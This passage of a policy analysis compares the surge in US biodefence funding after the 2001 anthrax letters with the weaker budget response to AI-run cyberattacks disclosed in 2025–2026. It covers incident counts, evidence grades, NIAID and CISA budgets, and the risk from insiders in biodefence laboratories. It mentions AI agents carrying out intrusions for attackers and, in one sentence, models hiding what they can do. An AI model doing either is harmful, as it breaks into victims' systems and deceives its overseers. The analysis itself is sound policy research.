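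These governments do not sell AI models, so they have less reason than Anthropic or Google to exaggerate what the models can do. But they do have an interest in larger security budgets, and they depend on what victims tell them. Still, so many agencies would be unlikely to report the same change within a fortnight if nothing had changed. Some of the increase may come from organisations learning to recognise and report attack frameworks.

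### How to read the count of 289

The most complete public tally is *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a website that Miessler compiles from published reports. By 17 November 2026, it listed 289 attacks since January 2023 in which attackers used AI or were credibly suspected of using it.

| Year | Reported attacks | Attacks in which AI did the attack work, alone or with some human direction | Share |
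|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 | 16% |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 | 45% |

The middle columns measure different things. In 197 of the 289 entries, AI merely assisted a person. These include fraud with faked video and a failed attempt to imitate the head of Ferrari with a cloned voice, which few people would call an intrusion. They also include eight cases from 2024, revealed in OpenAI's threat reports, in which hacking groups used ChatGPT as an assistant. AI was semi-autonomous in another 67 cases and ran the attack on its own in 25.

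That last figure seems to conflict with Google's claim to have found the first fully automated attack in November 2026, most likely because the two use different standards. If a person picks the victim and an agent then breaks into the network unaided, whether the agent ran the attack "on its own" depends on whether picking the victim counts as part of the attack. The best figure to compare with the 2025 campaign is probably the 92 cases in which AI did attack work, whether alone or partly directed.

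Each entry also has a grade for the strength of the evidence that the attackers used AI:

- *Confirmed* (146 entries) means that the AI developer, the victim, a government or the main investigator stated that they did, with evidence such as the developer's logs or recovered prompts.
- *Strong* (110) means that a credible security firm or agency inferred it from traces, such as comments in the code that read like a model's.
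- *Suspected* (33) covers thin or second-hand evidence, including an attacker's own boast.

Security Magazine describes research that offers persuasive but indirect evidence that a model wrote an attacker's commands during the attack. Analysts inferred this from a record of the commands. One clue was a planning note that had slipped in among them.

A case can receive the top grade, "confirmed", based on a developer's statement about its own model, without any independent check. The dataset records corroboration separately. Only 57 of the 289 attacks, about a fifth, have two or more independent publishers. Another 201 have one, and the site's only source for the remaining 31 is an incident database.

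The yearly totals count published reports, as the site warns, so they could understate the number of attacks or overstate their growth. Many attacks never appear. Anthropic alone had 832 well-documented accounts to study over 12 months, more than ten times the number of attacks listed for all of 2025, although many of those users may never have attacked anyone. The count would also rise even if attacks did not, provided that more firms looked for AI and more journalists wrote about it. An attack with obvious signs of AI also makes a better story than one without. Each operation counts once, whatever its size, so the attempt on Ferrari counts as much as a theft from thousands of companies.

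It is therefore unsafe to conclude that AI-run attacks have doubled, and the 45% figure covers only the attacks that people wrote up in 2026. But publicity alone is unlikely to explain a rise from none to 79 in two years, particularly when Google, Microsoft and several governments saw the same change from different positions.

### Scattered harm and late news

The number of attacks may matter less for budgets than how the harm is distributed. Most of these attacks harmed many victims at once, each fairly lightly. A ShinyHunters affiliate broke into a software provider and took data from about 200 of its customers, and a similar theft affected thousands of organisations. People whose records were stolen may never connect a later fraud with the breach. Nothing in the Swiss cases or the Microsoft report resembles the petrol queues after the Colonial Pipeline attack.

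Intrusions also tend to be disclosed late. The activist in Anthropic's report spent a month using access stolen from other customers. Anthropic published that case in September 2026, months after the events of the spring, alongside others that dated back to December. The FBI's alert came about three months after the first attacks it mentioned. By the time the public hears of an intrusion, investigators have often closed the accounts and the emergency is over.

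The news usually comes from a company, which rarely names the victims, perhaps for good reasons such as protecting customers or an investigation. But anonymous victims cannot testify to a committee about the damage, and legislators cannot tell whether any of the victims are constituents. Most of these cases therefore make poor focusing events in Birkland's sense, because the public cannot tell which place or community was harmed. The government warnings of November 2026 come closer, since they have official authority and the Swiss one concerned critical infrastructure, but they also left the victims unnamed.

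The official advice also puts most of the cost on the organisations at risk. The Swiss agency told them to install critical updates within 24 hours of release, and its director argued that agents "cannot get into a system" without a flaw (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Swiss cyber chief*). A company can follow that advice without new government funding or research into how the models behave.

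## How did the 2001 anthrax letters unlock biodefence money?

The recipients of the 2001 anthrax letters were widely known, whereas the victims of most AI-run attacks are anonymous and the public hears about the attacks late. Within about a year of the letters, the US government was spending several times as much on biodefence as before. But the letters came within weeks of September 11, so separating their effect from that of the hijackings takes some work.

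### The letters and their victims

In September and October 2001, someone mailed at least five envelopes of anthrax spores. According to the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), two, postmarked 18 September, went to the NBC newsreader Tom Brokaw and the *New York Post*. Another apparently went to a Florida publishing company, where a photo editor became the first person to die, although nobody ever found the envelope. Two more, postmarked 9 October, went to Senators Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy.

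The 2001 anthrax letters caused 22 cases of anthrax, five of them fatal. *Investigation of Bioterrorism-Related Anthrax, United States, 2001* (Jernigan, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2002) lists every case. Eleven people had the inhaled form, including all five who died, and 11 had the milder skin form. The total depends slightly on definitions, since it includes four skin cases that were only "suspected" and leaves out a laboratory worker who caught anthrax from the investigation's samples in March 2002. Some accounts give a different total, apparently because they count the dead twice. Roll Call's *Pharmaceuticals*, for example, reports five people killed and at least 22 others sickened, which would make at least 27.

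The letters disrupted many more people than they made ill. Investigators found spores in seven of the 26 buildings they tested on Capitol Hill, and about 10,000 people took antibiotics as a precaution. The Hart Senate Office Building, where Daschle's staff had opened his letter, stayed shut for three months, and the Brentwood mail centre in Washington, where two of the dead had worked, for more than two years.

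Investigators took until 2007 to trace the spores to a flask at the Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland. The Department of Justice concluded that Bruce Ivins, the scientist who kept the flask, had acted alone. He killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. In discussing his motive, the department said that his life's work "appeared destined for failure, absent an unexpected event". If that is right, he may have sent the letters partly to revive support for his field.

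### The budget before and after

The clearest research figures come from the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research. The table combines figures from NIAID's *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005) with government-wide figures from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Federal Funding for Biological Weapons Prevention and Defense* (2007). The civilian column includes NIAID's money.

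| Fiscal year | NIAID biodefence ($m) | All civilian agencies, without BioShield ($m) | Defense Department ($m) | Project BioShield ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 42 | 593 | 734 | – |
| 2002 | 187 | 3,924 | 1,046 | – |
| 2003 | 1,162, plus 371 for buildings | 4,551 | 1,053 | – |
| 2004 | 1,600 | 5,075 | 1,246 | 885 |
| 2005 | 1,658 | 5,705 | 1,335 | 2,469 |
| 2006 | 1,664 (estimate) | 5,043 | 1,679 | 0 |

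US fiscal year 2002 began on 1 October 2001, three days before officials announced the first anthrax case. Congress added emergency money to that year's budget. The 2003 budget was the first the White House proposed after the letters, and it brought a large increase in NIAID's funding.

*A race for new therapies, diagnostics, vaccines* reports different figures for the same increase, from a speech by Anthony Fauci, then NIAID's director. He put earlier spending at $50 million to $75 million a year, followed by a supplement of about $155 million in 2002 and $1.7 billion in the president's budget for 2003. His early figures are higher than NIAID's own $33 million for 2000 and $42 million for 2001, perhaps because he included work elsewhere in NIH. The $1.7 billion was a request, but NIAID received $1,162 million for research. Congress put another $371 million for biodefence in NIH's buildings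 account, for a total of about $1.5 billion.

NIAID's biodefence line grew by about 4% in 2004 if the buildings money is counted in both years. Without that adjustment it seems to grow by 38%, because the government moved the construction funds into research. Nearly all of the increase therefore came in the 2003 budget, and the line then stayed almost flat.

For the government as a whole, the jump came a year earlier. Civilian agencies spent more than six times as much on biodefence in 2002 as in 2001, mostly through the health department, whose funding rose from $324 million to almost $3 billion. The true increase may have been larger, because the 2001 civilian total already includes $175 million for the Postal Service, which was probably emergency money to deal with the letters.

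### Project BioShield

Drug companies have little reason to develop treatments for smallpox or inhaled anthrax, since they may never sell a dose. Project BioShield was meant to create a market for these treatments by letting the government promise to buy them up to eight years before delivery. The government could also allow the emergency use of products that regulators had not yet approved.

Congress set the money aside in advance to make the promise believable. According to the Congressional Research Service (2014), it appropriated $5.593 billion in one act for the ten years from 2004 to 2013, so BioShield appears in budget tables as occasional, very large sums. In *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014*, Sell and Watson (2013) warn that the amount allocated in a year is not the amount the programme spent that year, so they give totals with and without BioShield.

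The programme worked less well than its sponsors hoped. Large drug companies mostly stayed away, and officials cancelled the first big contract, for a new anthrax vaccine, when the small firm that had won it fell behind. In 2006 Congress created a new agency to support companies through the expensive middle stages of development. Although setting the money aside in advance made it harder to cut, Congress also took back or transferred $2.291 billion of the original sum, about 41%, some of which went to fighting influenza.

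### Why the money came

September 11 made the letters far more frightening than they would have been a year earlier. The sender encouraged the connection by writing "09-11-01" at the top of each letter, above threats to America and Israel. In *Twenty-Five Years After Amerithrax*, Mauroni (2026), a Pentagon analyst at the time, recalls widespread suspicion that al-Qaeda was responsible. For years investigators did not know whether they were looking for a state, a terrorist organisation or one person, and the unknown sender might post more letters.

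The letters also reached the people who vote on budgets. Officials tested 625 people who might have been exposed in the Hart building, and 28 of them had spores in their noses. Members of Congress usually learn about a disaster from officials and constituents, but this time their own staff were taking antibiotics. Roll Call credits the letters with prompting four laws, passed between 2002 and 2006, including the one that created BioShield. The personal danger probably made members act faster, but it is hard to prove that it changed their votes, since most would presumably have supported biodefence that autumn anyway.

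Proposals for biodefence were already circulating before the letters were sent. The discovery that Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, had tried and failed to make anthrax and botulinum weapons led to many American panels and reports in the 1990s. President Clinton issued directives on terrorism with unconventional weapons, and the government began a stockpile of medicines. *Chemical or Biological Terrorist Attacks* describes a programme that gave about 120 large cities tens of millions of dollars a year for training and equipment. In June 2001, an exercise called Dark Winter put former senior officials in charge of the response to an imagined smallpox attack. GAO's *Bioterrorism* (2001), published by Congress's auditors in the same month as the hijackings, found that federal programmes were fragmented and described concerns about the readiness of states and cities.

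These plans had attracted attention for years, but not billions in funding. Mauroni thinks that Congress and the executive branch "didn't really care enough" to build a serious capability before the letters. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had no emergency operations centre, and the Environmental Protection Agency had no procedure for cleaning spores from a public building. The 1990s are therefore a rough test of what proposals can achieve without an attack, which seems to be modest budgets and many documents.

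Finally, an existing agency could distribute the money. NIAID already spent about $2 billion a year, mostly on subjects other than biodefence, and had a working system for judging grant applications. It supported 95 biodefence research projects in 2001 and 741 in 2004. It began convening experts to write a biodefence strategy only in February 2002, the month the president sent Congress his request. But it could already find good researchers and pay them, which may matter more than having a finished plan.

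Readiness probably had more effect on which agency received the money than on whether the money was provided at all. According to NIAID, the administration had already decided to give some agency new funds for biodefence research, whether NIH, the Defense Department or the planned Department of Homeland Security. The choice of agency remained open for a while. Russo's *Biodefense funding struggle* reports that President Bush's plan for the new department would have given it NIAID's $1.7 billion, and that scientific societies warned against giving it too much control over research.

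### How much would September 11 have produced alone?

No budget document divides the increase in biodefence money between the September 11 hijackings and the anthrax letters. NIAID named both as the reason for its funding, and so did *Emerging Infectious Diseases*, a review of the institute's work over ten years. Timing doesn't help separate their effects either, because the first anthrax case was announced only 23 days after the hijackings.

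The breakdown of the spending is more informative. The Postal Service received $762 million for biological threats in fiscal 2001 and 2002 combined, and the Environmental Protection Agency spent $27 million on cleaning Capitol Hill. It is very hard to imagine the September 11 hijackings prompting either expense. These sums are therefore a minimum estimate of the spending the letters caused, though they are a small part of the total.

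The split between military and civilian spending is also consistent with the letters having driven the increase. Between 2001 and 2002, biodefence spending rose by about 43% at the Defense Department and more than sixfold elsewhere. The letters had exposed weaknesses in civilian institutions such as post offices, hospitals and public laboratories. However, September 11 was also an attack on civilians, and the Defense Department started from a larger base, so this evidence is only suggestive.

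However, much of the new effort concerned diseases other than anthrax. *Expanded Biodefense Role for the National Institutes of Health* (Fauci, 2002) listed smallpox, plague, tularemia, botulism and haemorrhagic fevers alongside anthrax as the major threats. In December 2002 the administration announced a plan to vaccinate about 10 million soldiers, health workers and emergency staff against smallpox. Fear of a second, worse attack by the September 11 terrorists explains this better than the five anthrax deaths do. The letters' role in BioShield is even more doubtful, because President Bush proposed it in January 2003, when his administration was also warning about Iraqi biological weapons.

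September 11 alone would probably have increased biodefence spending, perhaps severalfold at NIAID, where the starting point was so low. The 1990s programmes would have been among the first to receive counterterrorism money. But the letters meant that a biological attack, until then one of many imagined sequels, had already happened, and without them it seems unlikely that NIAID would have received $1.5 billion in the first full budget. Similarly, letters posted in a quiet year would probably have led to funding for decontamination, mail screening and a moderate research programme. Together, the two attacks had a greater effect than the sum of their separate effects.

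### The AI cyberattacks compared

The anthrax letters killed five people, while none of the AI cyberattacks disclosed by late 2026 is known to have killed anyone. This is probably not the most important difference between them. Five deaths is a small toll compared with others that Congress routinely tolerates, and it funded biodefence mainly out of fear of many more. A cyberattack that killed no one could arouse similar fear if people believed that the next one might shut down hospitals or the power supply.

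The anthrax letters and the AI-orchestrated cyberattacks differ more sharply in visibility. Television could show investigators in protective suits outside the Senate, and anyone who opened letters could imagine being the next victim. Stolen databases provide no similar images, and even the Swiss attacks on critical infrastructure caused no major disruption.

The victims differ too. The letters targeted famous journalists and two senators, one of them the majority leader. The known AI attacks mainly hit companies, foreign ministries and other agencies, along with the customers whose records they held. The French-speaking activist who broke into European political parties and media outlets chose the targets most similar to those of the letters, but stealing a party's data does not endanger its politicians' health as anthrax did.

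The two cases also differ in who announced them. In Florida, doctors saw bacteria consistent with anthrax on 3 October 2001, and officials announced the diagnosis the next day. Laboratories could then check one another's work. Jernigan and colleagues report that samples from four envelopes, 17 patient specimens and 106 places along the path of the mail were indistinguishable. The public waited about two months to learn of the 2025 espionage campaign, and the news came from Anthropic, whose product the spies had used. Readers who distrusted the company had no comparable evidence to test. The government warnings of November 2026 partly remove this weakness.

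Cyber defence already has agencies and contractors ready to receive new money, so it is at least as well placed as biodefence was. Alignment research is in a weaker position because it has no dedicated public institute of NIAID's size. NIAID's experience suggests that this could affect who gets the money as well as how much there is.

The largest difference may be that the anthrax letters followed September 11, which had prepared legislators to see them as the second attack in a war. No similar shock preceded the espionage campaign. If the anthrax money depended heavily on the two attacks coming together, the AI disclosures should lead to much less spending, even where they resemble the letters in other ways.

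### The five tests

The timing of the funding suggests that the anthrax letters prompted it. *Giants on Clay Feet*, a history of public health laboratories, dates the signing of a $2.9 billion bioterrorism appropriation to 10 January 2002, 14 weeks after the first announcement. It also notes that preparedness spending was already rising, but the earlier trend explains little of the increase. NIAID's biodefence budget had grown by 27% in 2001. Two more years at that rate would have brought it to about $68 million in 2003, less than a twentieth of what it received.

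The stated reason is almost as clear, although officials cited two attacks. NIAID, which received the money, also gave its explanation in 2005, when it was defending its budget against critics. Still, the explanation fits what Fauci said in 2002. He had understood that the White House wanted vaccines, treatments and diagnostic tests, and would not accept "we've learned a lot" as a result.

Microbiologists and NIAID disagreed publicly about whether the biodefence money was new. More than 750 microbiologists signed a letter to *Science* in 2005, complaining that biodefence had diverted resources from other research. NIAID replied that the funds were additional, and its totals support this. Its total budget grew by $1,267 million in 2003, and the part outside biodefence grew by 13.6%. Taking money from other diseases could not have produced both increases. But NIAID also admits that it relabelled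 some existing work, since it had previously paid for many studies of anthrax and plague out of general microbiology funds. The biodefence budget line therefore overstates the amount of new biodefence research, probably only slightly, given that just $42 million carried the label in 2001.

It is easier to tell which agencies received the money than what it was for. Sell and Watson calculate that of $78.8 billion in civilian biodefence funding between 2001 and the 2014 budget, $64.9 billion went to programmes that also had other aims, such as hospital readiness or basic research on infection. Counting only programmes with no other purpose would make the precedent less than a fifth as large. AI safety spending raises the same problem because it is also grouped with spending on other aims.

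The anthrax money lasted surprisingly long. Excluding BioShield, civilian funding stayed between about $5.5 billion and $6 billion a year from 2006 to 2013, although no further anthrax attack occurred. The decline was uneven. By the 2014 budget, grants for state and local preparedness were 30% below their 2002 level, and the president proposed funding a hospital programme at 46% below its 2006 level. Watson and Watson (2017), in *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs*, put total health security funding at $12.9 billion for 2017, only about 13% of it for bioterrorism, and complain of a decade of cuts to many programmes.

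Research funding held up better. NIAID's *Congressional Justification FY 2027* lists $1.95 billion in 2025 for outside research on biodefence and emerging infectious diseases, a broader category than the one NIAID used in 2005. Consumer prices had risen by more than half since then, so the funding had fallen in real terms, but it had lasted for over 20 years, which easily passes the test.

This funding may not last much longer. Scientific American's *Key NIH research institute told to remove references to 'pandemic preparedness'* reported in February 2026 that NIAID's staff had also been told to remove the word "biodefense" from its website, as part of a shift towards allergies, immune disorders and common infections. For 2027 the administration asked Congress for $1.32 billion for the biodefence category, 32% less than in 2025. It proposed almost exactly the same percentage cut to NIAID's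 other two lines of outside research, including HIV, so biodefence is losing its place as a named priority but does not face a deeper cut than the others. Meanwhile, CIDRAP's *Lawmakers criticize deal that would send NIH funds to Department of Defense* describes an agreement to move medical research money into military biodefence.

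## What did the anthrax money buy, and what did it leave out?

The letters carried only anthrax, but in March 2002 NIAID (2002) published a research agenda that also covered smallpox, plague, tularemia, botulism and viral haemorrhagic fevers such as Ebola. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had already put all six in Category A, its class for the gravest bioterrorist threats. Diseases in this class cause many deaths or serious illness, spread fairly easily, and might cause panic or need special preparation by health services.

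These criteria measure how much harm an attack would do, not how likely one is. Smallpox therefore qualified along with anthrax, even though nobody had sent smallpox through the mail. Malaria did not qualify, although it kills far more people every year than either disease.

For each disease, NIAID planned to study the microbe and the body's immune response, to develop vaccines, treatments and diagnostic tests, and to provide resources such as animal models and secure laboratories. Fauci predicted that this work would also help against drug-resistant tuberculosis and influenza, and that the immunology might help against cancer. But the whole plan was for protecting people after someone had released a microbe, and other agencies were responsible for stopping attackers from getting one.

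The list soon grew. By 2005, NIAID's biodefence funds supported research on more than 50 organisms, including salmonella, influenza and the SARS virus.

### Dividing the 2003 request

The president asked Congress for $1,473 million in new biodefence money for NIH in 2003. *Bioterror Buys a Budget Boost* (2002), by the AIDS campaign organisation Treatment Action Group, reports that about 36% of it was for drug screening, diagnostics and animal models, 29% for secure laboratories and tighter security, 26% for basic research and 9% for clinical trials. The emphasis on applied work fits Fauci's statement that the White House wanted products.

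CIDRAP's *Proposed 2003 HHS budget includes a 45% boost in bioterrorism-related spending* gives the official breakdown of the full $1,748 million request, which includes money NIH already had. It lists $250 million to buy anthrax vaccine, which the other breakdown does not show separately. This purchase was about 14% of the request and is the only item in either breakdown reserved for anthrax.

Spending on buildings came early. Government Executive's *NIH seeks to sustain increased biological defense funding* (2002) reports that NIH expected to need $421 million less for facilities in 2006 than in 2003, and hoped for $497 million more for research, some of it in the new centres. The first budget therefore also created pressure to spend more later, since it is hard to build a secure laboratory and then refuse to fund the work inside it.

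The vaccine purchase took money from other research. NIH had never bought medicines, and Congress withdrew the $250 million because it decided that NIH should not start. The administration still wanted the vaccine, and Fauci told Birmingham (2003), in *The growing pains of biodefense*, that this left him with "an unfunded mandate". He found $233 million over two years in NIAID's existing budgets. Half of the first year's share came from outside biodefence, including from AIDS research. NIAID saved the money by cutting six months from grants, so a five-year award lasted four and a half years.

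If the two years' shares were equal, other programmes lost about $58 million, or 2.4% of NIAID's non-biodefence budget for 2003. That budget still grew by $292 million that year. The loss was small, but it contradicts NIAID's later assurance that biodefence funds "did not and will not divert resources" from other infectious diseases.

### Did biodefence crowd out other research?

The 2005 letter from microbiologists made a much larger claim, that NIH's priorities had caused a "massive efflux" of money, institutions and people from other work on microbes. Richard Ebright, a Rutgers University scientist, organised the letter, and 758 researchers who had received NIH grants or helped to award them signed it. Their evidence was a count of grants before and after the change. The last column below adjusts for the second period being eight months shorter.

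| Subject of the grant | 1996–2000 | 2001–January 2005 | Change | Change in yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority bioweapons agents | 33 | 497 | 15 times as many | 17 times as many |
| Other disease-causing microbes | 627 | 457 | −27% | −16% |
| Model microbes used in basic research | 490 | 289 | −41% | −32% |

The signatories also objected to the priority itself. Bonnie Bassler, a Princeton microbiologist quoted in California Healthline's *Scientists Send Petition to NIH Over Concerns About Shift in Funds*, contrasted the five anthrax deaths with the huge numbers of people who die of malaria, cholera and other infections every year.

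NIAID raised three objections to the count. One was that the periods were unequal, which is true but explains less than half of the fall in either group. Another was that the NIH database Ebright used was unsuited to such comparisons, because a grant whose summary mentions plague may not study plague. After 2001, scientists had good reason to mention anthrax or plague in their summaries, so the descriptions of some projects may have changed more than the research itself.

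NIAID's remaining objection was probably the most serious. The signatories had counted only grants that passed through four of NIH's review panels, but the number of panels handling bacterial physiology rose from 21 to 30 between 2000 and 2004. If the new panels took over some of the applications, the signatories' count would fall even if the total number of grants did not.

NIAID's table shows no collapse in research project grants outside biodefence. They rose from 3,242 in 2001 to 3,478 in 2003, then fell to an estimated 3,280 in 2005. NIAID attributed the drop to the rising cost of each grant while its budget was flattening. The number of biodefence grants grew about ninefold over the same four years. But these totals cover everything the institute studies, from AIDS to asthma, and the letter was about bacteria and other microbes. Basic bacteriology could have shrunk by a third without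 changing the totals much. NIAID also published a graph in which bacterial physiology grants rose sharply from 2003, but the graph did not separate biodefence grants from the rest, which was the point in dispute.

So NIAID's figures are good evidence that its other research as a whole did not lose money. The signatories' figures give some reason to think that one part of it received less support, but they don't show how much less.

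Evidence from NIAID gives better support to the letter's claim about people. In 2004 the institute funded 25.9% of biodefence applications and 23.5% of others, so biodefence applicants had only a slight advantage. But the number of awards behind these rates implies that about a quarter of all applications were for biodefence, which had accounted for under 3% of NIAID's grants in 2001. Researchers had evidently turned towards the new money, or at least redescribed their work to suit it. NIAID answered the worry that scientists were leaving other fields by saying that they were still adding to knowledge of infectious disease, and did not deny that they were leaving.

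Biodefence may not have been the only cause of the discontent. In *NIH scientists criticize agency*, Miller describes a second letter, from 77 of NIH's own scientists, who also thought its priorities neglected basic science but did not blame biodefence in the same way.

Fauci's main defence was that microbiologists could not have had this money for anything else, because otherwise another department would have spent it on similar work without NIH's scientists to review the applications. The president's plan for Homeland Security makes this believable. So does an anonymous scientist quoted in Scientific American's *Postal Anthrax Aftermath*, who recalled Fauci saying he had accepted an unrealistic target to keep other departments from getting the job. The target was a vaccine and drugs for each of some two dozen diseases within ten years. Six years later, no company was manufacturing any of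 them commercially, although new anthrax and smallpox vaccines were in the last stage of development.

If Fauci was right, the money did not come at the expense of tuberculosis research, because Congress would not have approved it for tuberculosis. That answers the charge that NIAID diverted funds, but not Bassler's objection that the country had chosen the wrong priority, which grant data cannot settle. People arguing over AI misuse and alignment research can easily confuse the same two complaints.

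### One hazard or several?

Sell and Watson classed a programme as biodefence alone only if it dealt entirely with deliberate biological threats to civilians. This definition includes BioWatch, a federal system for detecting released microbes early, but excludes hospital preparedness grants, because a hospital that can handle a surge of anthrax patients can also handle one after some other disaster. Of the $6.69 billion requested for 2014, $835 million (12%) was for biodefence alone and the rest was for programmes with several aims.

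The narrow share was higher at first, at 26% for 2001 to 2005, but most of that was Project BioShield. Without BioShield, the share fell from 14% in those years to just under 9% for 2010 to 2013. Bookkeeping may explain some of this decline, because agencies merged certain biodefence programmes into larger budget lines where analysts could no longer identify them.

The split also depends heavily on how Sell and Watson classified NIAID's biodefence research. They put it among the programmes with several aims because it includes basic work on immunity and on how infections cause disease. That describes the science fairly, but NIAID received the money because of terrorism and built the programme from a list of terrorist threats. Counting the research as biodefence only would raise the narrow share for 2001 to 2005 from 26% to roughly 45%. The large multi-purpose share is therefore better evidence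 of what the money could be useful for than of why Congress provided it.

According to Watson and Watson, by 2017 the federal programmes that grew up after 2001 covered natural epidemics and accidental releases as well as attacks. But *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* found no quantitative assessment of how far American health security spending had reduced the chance of bioterrorism or a pandemic. It cites a World Bank estimate that $1.9 billion to $3.4 billion a year for five years would bring every country's human and animal health systems up to minimum standards and prevent at least a fifth of pandemics. The United States spent more than that on civilian biodefence every year from 2002. A planner who set out to reduce infectious disease in general, rather than to respond to an attack on Americans, would probably have spent more of that money abroad.

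### More laboratories, more insiders

The FBI made its case against Ivins public in August 2008. If the FBI was right, the attack came from inside a biodefence laboratory, and the government had responded by building many more such laboratories.

These laboratories are classified by the precautions they take. Level 3 is for microbes that can cause lethal infections through the air, such as anthrax in riskier experiments. Level 4 is for those like Ebola that usually have no vaccine or cure. Rhodes (2007), chief technologist of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), told Congress in *High-Containment Biosafety Laboratories* that the number of level 4 laboratories had risen from five before the 2001 attacks to 15, including some still under construction or only planned. GAO reported in *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009) that seven were operating in June 2009 and that it expected 13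 once the new ones opened.

The growth at level 3 was larger and harder to measure. Rhodes counted 1,356 laboratories registered to work with the most tightly regulated microbes, but no agency tracked the rest. Time reported that one federal survey in 2005 had found 277 level 3 laboratories and another had found more than 600, and that Rhodes thought the true figure was in the thousands.

Nobody had worked out how many labs the country needed. GAO found that each agency had judged its own requirements and built what Congress would pay for. GAO considered this understandable in an emergency but still could not justify it seven years later. By April 2004, NIH had announced plans for 20 times its existing level 4 space. John La Montagne, then NIAID's deputy director, admitted that he could not say whether the right increase was sixfold or a hundredfold until someone assessed the need.

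The additional laboratories gave more people access to live bioweapons agents. Ebright told Scientific American that about 15,000 people at 400 institutions had such access, 20 to 30 times as many as before. He was a leading critic of the programme, so the multiple should be treated with some caution, but Time also put the workforce at 15,000 or more and reported that most were new to such microbes.

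Rhodes gave his warning at the same hearing, in October 2007. With so much unknown, he said, "I would have to say we are at greater risk". He cited the growing number of laboratories and the inexperience of the new ones. He was thinking mostly of accidents and weak oversight, since the FBI did not name Ivins for another ten months. Richard Besser of the CDC defended the expansion, saying it would produce better diagnostic tests and vaccines.

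After the FBI's announcement, GAO extended the warning to insiders, noting that having more skilled scientists may raise the risk that one of them turns to crime. But it also noted that Ivins, even if guilty, was one person in about 60 years, during which several thousand scientists and technicians had the same opportunity.

One case is far too few to establish a rate. Taken literally, one attack in 60 years and a twentyfold increase in access would imply an attack every three years, but none had followed by the time GAO reported. The increase may have been smaller than Ebright thought, the new security rules may have helped, or the risk may depend on something other than the number of people with access.

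The episode does show how little assurance staff screening can give. Ivins passed a lie detector test about the attacks, and in the early months he advised the FBI and analysed spores from the letters. In November 2007 his laboratory barred him from its high-containment rooms, but at about the same time it certified him under its staff reliability programme.

All of this assumes that the FBI had the right man, an assumption GAO was careful not to make. Other staff may have had access to Ivins's flask of spores, and some 100 scientists had access to the strain. GAO considered it unclear whether the spores in the letters came directly from the flask or from a new batch grown from it. It also thought that Ivins's death made his motive impossible to prove, which weakens the suggestion that he wanted to rescue his own field. But doubts about Ivins matter less for laboratory policy than for his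 reputation, because another insider with access to that flask would point to the same weakness.

### Form, source or wider hazard?

Investigators took years to settle on a source for the attack, so Congress could hardly have directed the first budgets at it. But people were already publicly discussing the possibility of an insider. In February 2002, the month the president sent his budget request to Congress, Treatment Action Group mentioned speculation that a researcher had mailed the letters to wake the country up, and remarked that such a person had been "astonishingly successful".

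The government dealt with this possibility mainly through rules. A 2002 law required every facility that held the listed microbes to register and tighten security, and it restricted who could handle them. The FBI checked people's records before they could have access. The 2003 request included some money for guarding laboratories but combined it with the money for building them. The amount for new security was probably much smaller than that for research. The research programme was six years old when the FBI named Ivins, and spending continued at about the same level.

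Anthrax vaccine, mail screening and decontamination, which addressed the attack directly, received only a small part of the money. Most of the early research money went to the broader threat of someone deliberately releasing a dangerous microbe, including smallpox, which would be worse than the anthrax letters. Work on natural disease benefited later, largely because the recipients had reasons to use the money for other purposes too. NIAID's scientists wanted to study infection in general, and health departments needed staff who would be useful in years without an attack.

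If AI-orchestrated attacks had the same effect, governments would fund defence against AI-enabled hacking in general, including kinds of attack that nobody has yet carried out. The models, like the laboratories, would be the source of the dangerous ability, and governments might regulate them before funding research on them. Alignment research would then depend on how recipients used money meant for something else. For example, an institute funded to test whether models can hack might also study whether they hide what they can do. As with the laboratories, the wider access to capable models that some defenders want would increase the number of people who could misuse them.

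## What money for cyber and misuse defence followed the disclosures?

President Bush signed a $2.9 billion bioterrorism appropriation 14 weeks after officials announced the first anthrax case. In the 14 weeks after Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign, members of Congress wrote letters, heard Graham testify and agreed on a smaller budget for the agency that defends civilian government networks. Other decisions in 2026 were more favourable to cyber defence, especially in Britain, but most are hard to trace to an attack.

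### Congress and its cyber agency

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, protects the networks of civilian federal agencies and helps states, hospitals and utilities protect theirs. It is the closest counterpart to NIAID in 2001 because it already had the staff, contracts and budget line for Congress to spend more, but its funding fell.

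| Date | Decision | Funding for CISA |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2025 | Enacted budget | About $2.8bn |
| June 2025 | House subcommittee's bill for 2026 | $2.7bn |
| November 2025 | *Anthropic discloses the espionage campaign* | – |
| January 2026 | House and Senate negotiators' agreement for 2026 | About $2.6bn |
| April 2026 | President's proposal for 2027 | Slightly over $2bn |
| June 2026 | House bill for 2027 | $2.4bn |

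The decline in CISA's budget began before the disclosure. MeriTalk reported in June 2025 that the House subcommittee had approved $134 million less than CISA received for 2025, while the Trump administration wanted a cut of $495 million. Negotiators published their agreement in January 2026, two months after the campaign became public. It included money for "critical" posts, according to Federal News Network's *DHS spending bill bolsters staffing at CISA, FEMA, Secret Service* (2026). But that money would let CISA hire back some of the people it had lost, so it was probably a response more to the previous year's staff cuts than to any attack. CyberScoop's *Hill Dems hammer GOP for $250M CISA budget cut* puts CISA's total for 2026 at $2.6 billion, slightly less than the subcommittee had approved the previous summer.

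In April the president proposed a much deeper cut for 2027. CyberScoop's *Trump budget proposal would cut hundreds of millions more from CISA* (2026) found a reduction of $707 million in one budget document and $361 million in another, possibly because the two documents started from different baselines. Either cut would leave CISA with slightly more than $2 billion, down from roughly $3 billion when Trump returned to office. *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections* (Clark and Mannix, 2026) reports that the cut could mean 900 more layoffs.

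To justify its proposed 2027 cut to CISA, the White House reused language from its 2026 budget summary, which it had published months before the disclosure. Officials evidently did not think the espionage campaign called for a new argument. They again proposed ending programmes that CISA had already shut, and much of their complaint concerned the agency's former work on misinformation, which the administration regarded as censorship.

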